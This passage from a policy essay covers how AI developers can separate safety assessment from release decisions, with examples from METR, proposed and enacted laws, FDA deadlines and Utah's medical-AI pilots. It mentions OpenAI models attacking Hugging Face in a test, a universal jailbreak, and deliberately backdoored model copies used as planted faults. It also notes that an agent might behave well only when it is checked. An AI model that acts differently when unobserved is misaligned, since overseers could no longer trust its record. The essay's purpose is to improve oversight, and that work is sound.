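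Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Another concern is that METR accepts free computing credits and that some of its money can be traced to Coefficient Giving, which funds nonprofits and whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation METR grew out of, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

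The most serious of these objections is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report. METR's staff know this, and the admission in the Hugging Face report suggests that the risk of losing access does affect an assessor's choices. Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, and in November METR published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own. That counts against the claim that METR can't criticise the company, but Anthropic can still end its access. A fixed-term contract that the developer could not cancel because of a finding would answer part of the objection.

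Part of the disagreement is about what to call METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An assessor that only supplies evidence needs less independence than one whose approval counts as proof of safety, because others can examine the evidence.

Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators, makes a related case in a personal essay. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists who gain less from rapid progress could join the argument over standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which would make evaluators' friendships matter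 less.

Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, and Cotra accepts that secrecy and limited staff make full publication impossible. Even the Hugging Face report left out the prompts the team gave its AI analysts. Publishing evidence also leaves the decision to others. A law can require a certificate before a release, but can't easily require published evidence to be convincing. Certification is the better choice once people agree on what a system must demonstrate to count as safe, but Cotra's main point is that they don't yet.

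Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test, the first team's social ties matter less. Interviews and judgments about confidential data are hard to repeat, so assessors who rely on them need to be more independent.

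### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Licensing assessors is one way to make them less dependent on an invitation. Kalkar and colleagues describe verification organisations that would have to show expertise and independence to a supervising body, which could also check that they still met its standards. A verifier that was lenient to please one client might then lose its licence and all its business. Lawmakers, rather than the verifiers, would decide which systems need an assessment.

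Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system and to stated uses. This would prevent a company from using an old approval to promote a new model, but it would also require a lot of work. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months. At the current pace, a developer might release three models between assessments.

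In September, California passed SB 813, the first US framework for licensing outside assessors. Assessors can apply for a state designation, but developers don't have to use a designated assessor. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five organisations, and Virginia is studying whether the idea would work there. So far, assessors' findings in these states bind nobody, but they could influence a court or a large customer, and a later law could require developers to obtain an assessment.

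Insurers could base premiums on an assessor's findings. In the release example used earlier, a model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous after an alarm and about a 1% chance after a clean test. Suppose the law requires developers to insure the first 10 of the 100 units of harm that a dangerous model would do. A fair premium would be about 0.1 after a clean test and 3 after an alarm. The expected benefit of releasing after an alarm is about 1.4, so a developer would hold the model back even though nobody had forbidden its release. If the law required only 4 units of cover, the premium after an alarm would be about 1.2, and the developer would pay it and release the model.

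An insurer has its own money at stake, much like the bank in Berg's study. It would want to know about a danger before selling a policy, and it could refuse to insure a developer that turned its assessors away. But insurers set prices mainly from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to learn from. The worst harms might also exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as agents deleting customers' data, than to the dangers that most concern METR.

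### What laws, pledges and bills require

Most current rules require a developer to let outsiders look, without giving the outsiders' findings any force.

| Measure | Status | Role of outsiders | Can a finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Independent evaluators test models | Only if the developer agrees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | Not by itself |
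| White House accord | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors | Only if the developer agrees |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposed | Government or other evaluators | Yes, if the government acts on it |

The EU's code of practice, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The company then judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator's warning becomes part of the company's safety assessment, and the company can decide how much weight to give it.

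Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. A developer could pass by publishing a framework and following it, even if the framework permitted a dangerous release. The audit is still useful, because the public would learn from it whether the developer had kept its promises.

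Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January. The companies may therefore sign contracts before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, leaving them to propose the terms themselves. OpenAI has presented its four pilots as part of its effort to meet its commitments under the accord.

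Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide what counts as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

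The difference between approving and blocking a release becomes important when an assessment is unfinished. An understaffed regulator would delay releases if developers need approval, but would let unexamined models through if developers can release them unless the government blocks them in time.

Officials with the power to act on a finding can't use it if nobody reports the finding to them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only those that happened outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill, even though the sponsors cited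 it as an example of why the law was needed.

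## Setting deadlines and deciding when to end a split

A finding can reach the right person and still come too late. When METR published its five reviews of Anthropic's reports, Anthropic was already using the models those reports covered. To shorten such delays, a developer first has to know what causes them, because a split accounts for only part of the time.

### Where the time goes

Lag starts when a finding becomes available, but a fused team may have its finding weeks before a separate assessor would. A fair comparison therefore counts time from when the model is ready for testing. The table gives invented figures, in days.

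| Part | Fused team | Split | Added by the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Doing the assessment | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Waiting for a decision | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Carrying it out | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 35 | 21 |

The split causes all of the wait for access and most of the wait for a decision. It also lengthens the assessment, because an assessor new to the system has to learn how it works. It doesn't affect how long the decision takes to carry out. Air safety recommendations often take years to carry out, and aircraft would not be refitted any sooner if the investigators were merged with the regulator.

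In this example, 16 of the 21 extra days are spent waiting. By the break-even formula, a split would justify all 21 days for the strictest decider in the earlier release example. For the decider who dismisses 40% of alarms, it would justify only about five, so that split would be worthwhile only if the developer removed the waiting.

The assessment itself is harder to shorten. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Testers can run a thousand such prompts in an afternoon. But if an agent works on a task for two days, testing it on that task takes at least two days, however many testers there are.

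### Who gains from delay

If a model can't be released until someone clears it, every day of delay costs the developer money, so it has a reason to open its systems and answer questions promptly. The decider has less reason to hurry, because people will blame an official who clears a dangerous product, but customers who had to wait for a good one seldom complain. Delay also benefits the developer's rivals.

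If a release goes ahead unless somebody stops it, the developer gains from a slow assessment. Suppose a law permits release 30 days after the developer gives notice, and the assessor needs 20 days. A developer that takes 15 days to arrange access leaves the assessor five days short without refusing anything. If the law instead barred release until the assessment was finished, the same delay would postpone the developer's own launch. The law could remove the advantage by starting the 30 days only when the assessor has full access, though somebody would then have to settle disputes about what counts as full access.

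A dispute in Utah shows how much the second rule favours whoever is already operating. In January 2026, the state agreed to let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board considered itself best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. But the state's AI office found that the programme was "operating safely" and declined to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more in vetting future pilots.

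The office may have been right. Physicians were still overseeing the system then, and slides from the State of Utah describe later improvements, including the removal of one drug from the list and outside validation of the reported data. But the board had to argue for stopping a programme that had been running for about three months. If the state had needed the board's approval first, Doctronic would have had to argue for starting it.

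### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines are the usual remedy for a slow decider. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for a promise of faster decisions. By 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines weren't the only cause.

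*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched together in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

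FDA staff objected that the data contained errors, and reported that the differences were not statistically significant after correcting the errors. Carpenter and colleagues then reanalysed corrected data and still found an association, though a weaker one. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other co-authors again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and serious safety warnings. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had cut short the final discussions.

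None of these studies assigned deadlines at random. Difficult applications take longer, so drugs approved at the last minute might have been riskier anyway. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, whose applications were presumably at least as difficult. The deadlines probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain, and it has to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs sooner.

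FDA reviewers faced pressure to approve applications before a deadline, even though they could also meet it by sending an application back with questions. An AI developer that sets a deadline should therefore record how close to the deadline each model was cleared. It could limit the initial release of models cleared in the last few days, and pause the clock if it sends the assessor important material late.

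### How long outside evaluators get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's model o3 had less than a week for their safety checks before the planned release. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so "in a relatively short time".

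These figures don't cover all the outside testing of o3. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. A tester might therefore have had weeks with an early version and only days with the released model.

The assessment times published for 2026 cover very different kinds of work. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring by one METR employee and a six-day investigation at OpenAI by three people. These took similar amounts of work, about 15 and 18 person-days respectively. The government's voluntary arrangement of June 2026 allows up to 30 days before a release but guarantees no minimum.

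A developer that wants outsiders to judge whether its testers had enough time should publish how many person-days they spent testing, which version they tested, and how long before release they received the final version. The last figure matters most for the release decision, which testers can hardly affect if they receive the final model the day before launch.

### Shortening the wait without merging the roles

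The assessor can start during training, and so have access, working tests and some idea of where the model is weak by the time the final version is ready. But later training can change the results. Suppose an assessor ran 30 tests on an early version, and three would now give a different answer. Rerunning ten at random on the final model would have a 72% chance of including at least one of those three. Choosing the tests that the latest training was most likely to affect would improve the odds. The developer also has to keep early results away from the people choosing between versions, or the tests will lose their value as held-out checks.

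An assessor can also work continuously, so it doesn't have to negotiate access for each model. In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out that summer. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. The institute's access to non-public resources helped it find failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce.

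Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because it lets evaluators follow changes and check that a repair still works. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would stop a developer from preparing for them.

Assessors who work continuously with a development team risk becoming part of it. An evaluator who suggested a safeguard in March may be reluctant to call it useless in June. The National Academies committee saw the same risk in software teams that attended the developers' meetings. A developer could ask people who had no part in the earlier rounds to do the last one, though this would give up some of the time that continuous work saves.

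The developer and assessor can shorten the wait for a decision by agreeing in advance which result triggers which action, so they don't need to meet to discuss what a result means. For example, they might agree that if a model helps with a dangerous task in more than 2% of attempts, the developer will withhold that ability until a new safeguard passes the same test.

Such a list covers only problems that somebody foresaw. Some testers thought GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, but that would not have matched anything on the list. A fixed limit also gives engineers a reason to aim just under it, at 1.9% for example. It is safer if a bad result stops the release automatically but a good result still needs a person's approval. A developer can allow for vague doubts by letting any tester trigger a short delay, say three days, to find out what is wrong.

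### How to test a split

It may be hard to tell from past releases whether a split works. In the earlier release example, a split with the strictest decider changes only about 7% of decisions, so there is about a 50% chance that it would change none of the decisions on ten releases in a row, even though it is worth having.

A developer can learn more quickly by planting faults. Engineers could train a copy of a model to insert a security flaw whenever it writes code for a certain customer, then submit it as an ordinary release candidate. One person outside both teams would know about the fault and would cancel the release if nobody else did. This exercise tests the whole path from the model to the decision, while planted flags test whether a reviewer pays attention.

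Suppose the developer plants 20 faults. The assessor finds 16, the report describes 14 of them clearly, and the decider acts on nine. The largest loss is at the decision, so hiring better testers would do little good. To compare the split with a fused role, the developer also has to give similar faults to a team that both assesses and decides. If that team acts on 25% of the faults and the separate decider acts on 45%, the developer would need about 90 faults in each arrangement to detect the difference reliably. Few developers could run this comparison on decisions about whole models, but they could run it on smaller decisions, such as whether to accept a change to an agent's permissions.

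Real decisions should leave a record too. Before reading the assessor's report, the decider can write down what they would do without it. After reading it, they record their final decision and, if it goes against the finding, why. A year later, somebody can check whether those reasons were right. An absence of overrides is hard to interpret, because assessors may have learned to report only what the decider will accept. Comparing the assessors' first drafts with their final reports would help show whether this has happened.

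OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments partly as a way to confirm the company's safety claims. Confirmation has some value even if it doesn't change the release decision, particularly for customers and regulators, but they can often get it after the release. A developer should not delay a release for an assessment that nobody expects to affect the decision.

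Some assessments need to be repeated by a second team that doesn't know the first result or what the executives hope to hear. The two teams' rate of agreement should be compared with the normal rate between competent assessors. The State of Utah reported, for example, that in early data from Doctronic's pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two teams assessing the same model agree no more often than chance would predict, the decider is waiting for a result that is mostly noise.

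The developer should also record the start and end dates of each of the four parts of lag, separately for urgent and minor findings. The combined average can be the same whether urgent findings take a day and minor ones a month, or the reverse.

If the decider acts on no more of the planted faults than a fused team would, and real findings almost never change the decider's plans, the split adds nothing but delay. Findings that regularly arrive after the release are another bad sign, but giving the assessor earlier access might fix that. Poor results don't always justify merging the roles. If the assessor finds the faults and the decider ignores them, the developer needs a different decider.

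These tests can also underrate a split that works by deterrence. Engineers who expect an outsider to examine their model may fix its faults beforehand, leaving little to find. Berg makes the same point about loan officers in the comparison with the devil's advocate. The only way to measure this effect is to withdraw the separate check in some cases and see whether the work gets worse.

### Withdrawing a check in stages

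Utah is trying a gradual withdrawal with a second medical AI, made by Nolla Health. The system photographs a patient's face from five angles, asks about symptoms, and can prescribe a topical acne treatment from a preapproved list. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
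| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription beforehand | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Until the pilot ends |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) differs in some details. It mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, the pilot first holds each prescription until somebody clears it, then lets prescriptions go ahead while a physician looks for mistakes.

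Good results alone don't move the pilot to the next stage, because the company must get the state's written approval as well as reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events. With 100 cases, the agreement test is reasonably strict. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases, and a system at exactly 96% would pass about four times in five.

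If physicians find no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is roughly 3/n. This bound is the largest error rate p for which the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, is still at least 5%. It is about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they find no errors in the first 250, the bound is about 1.2%.

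The bound covers only errors that physicians notice. If they notice 80% of errors, the bound after 100 cases rises from 3% to about 3.7%. The final stage also detects new problems slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.6% are wrong. A 10% sample would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six errors. Reviewing every side effect helps catch mistakes that hurt somebody, but not prescriptions that don't work.

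A run of 500 clean cases is almost no evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. If a system seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that the first 500 will be unharmed. To show that the rate is below one in a million, physicians would need to see about three million cases without serious harm. Acne cream is a sensible place to start because the worst likely outcome is mild. If an AI agent can delete a company's data or help somebody make a weapon, a single failure could outweigh the benefits of all its clean cases. A developer should keep a separate decider for those actions, whatever the agent's record on ordinary work.

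The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones. If Nolla changes the model after 500 patients, the new version might behave mostly like the old one, but it has no record of its own and the 0.6% bound no longer applies. Even an unchanged model may be used on new kinds of patients, and a single wrong rule could produce the same error in all of them. A more capable agent might also be able to tell when nobody is checking, and behave well only in the reviewed cases.

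Utah has kept some control over changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal and safety protocol. The agreement lasts 12 months, states that it is not an endorsement, and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Nolla therefore still has a financial reason to avoid mistakes even when physicians read only a tenth of the prescriptions.

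An AI developer could use the same stages to end a split that rarely changes a decision. The separate decider would first approve every case, then review all of them afterwards, and finally read a random sample. The developer should decide beforehand which events would bring back the earlier stage, such as one serious error, a new model or a new kind of task. After a minor update, a few weeks of full review may be enough if the developer can easily undo any mistakes made in the meantime.
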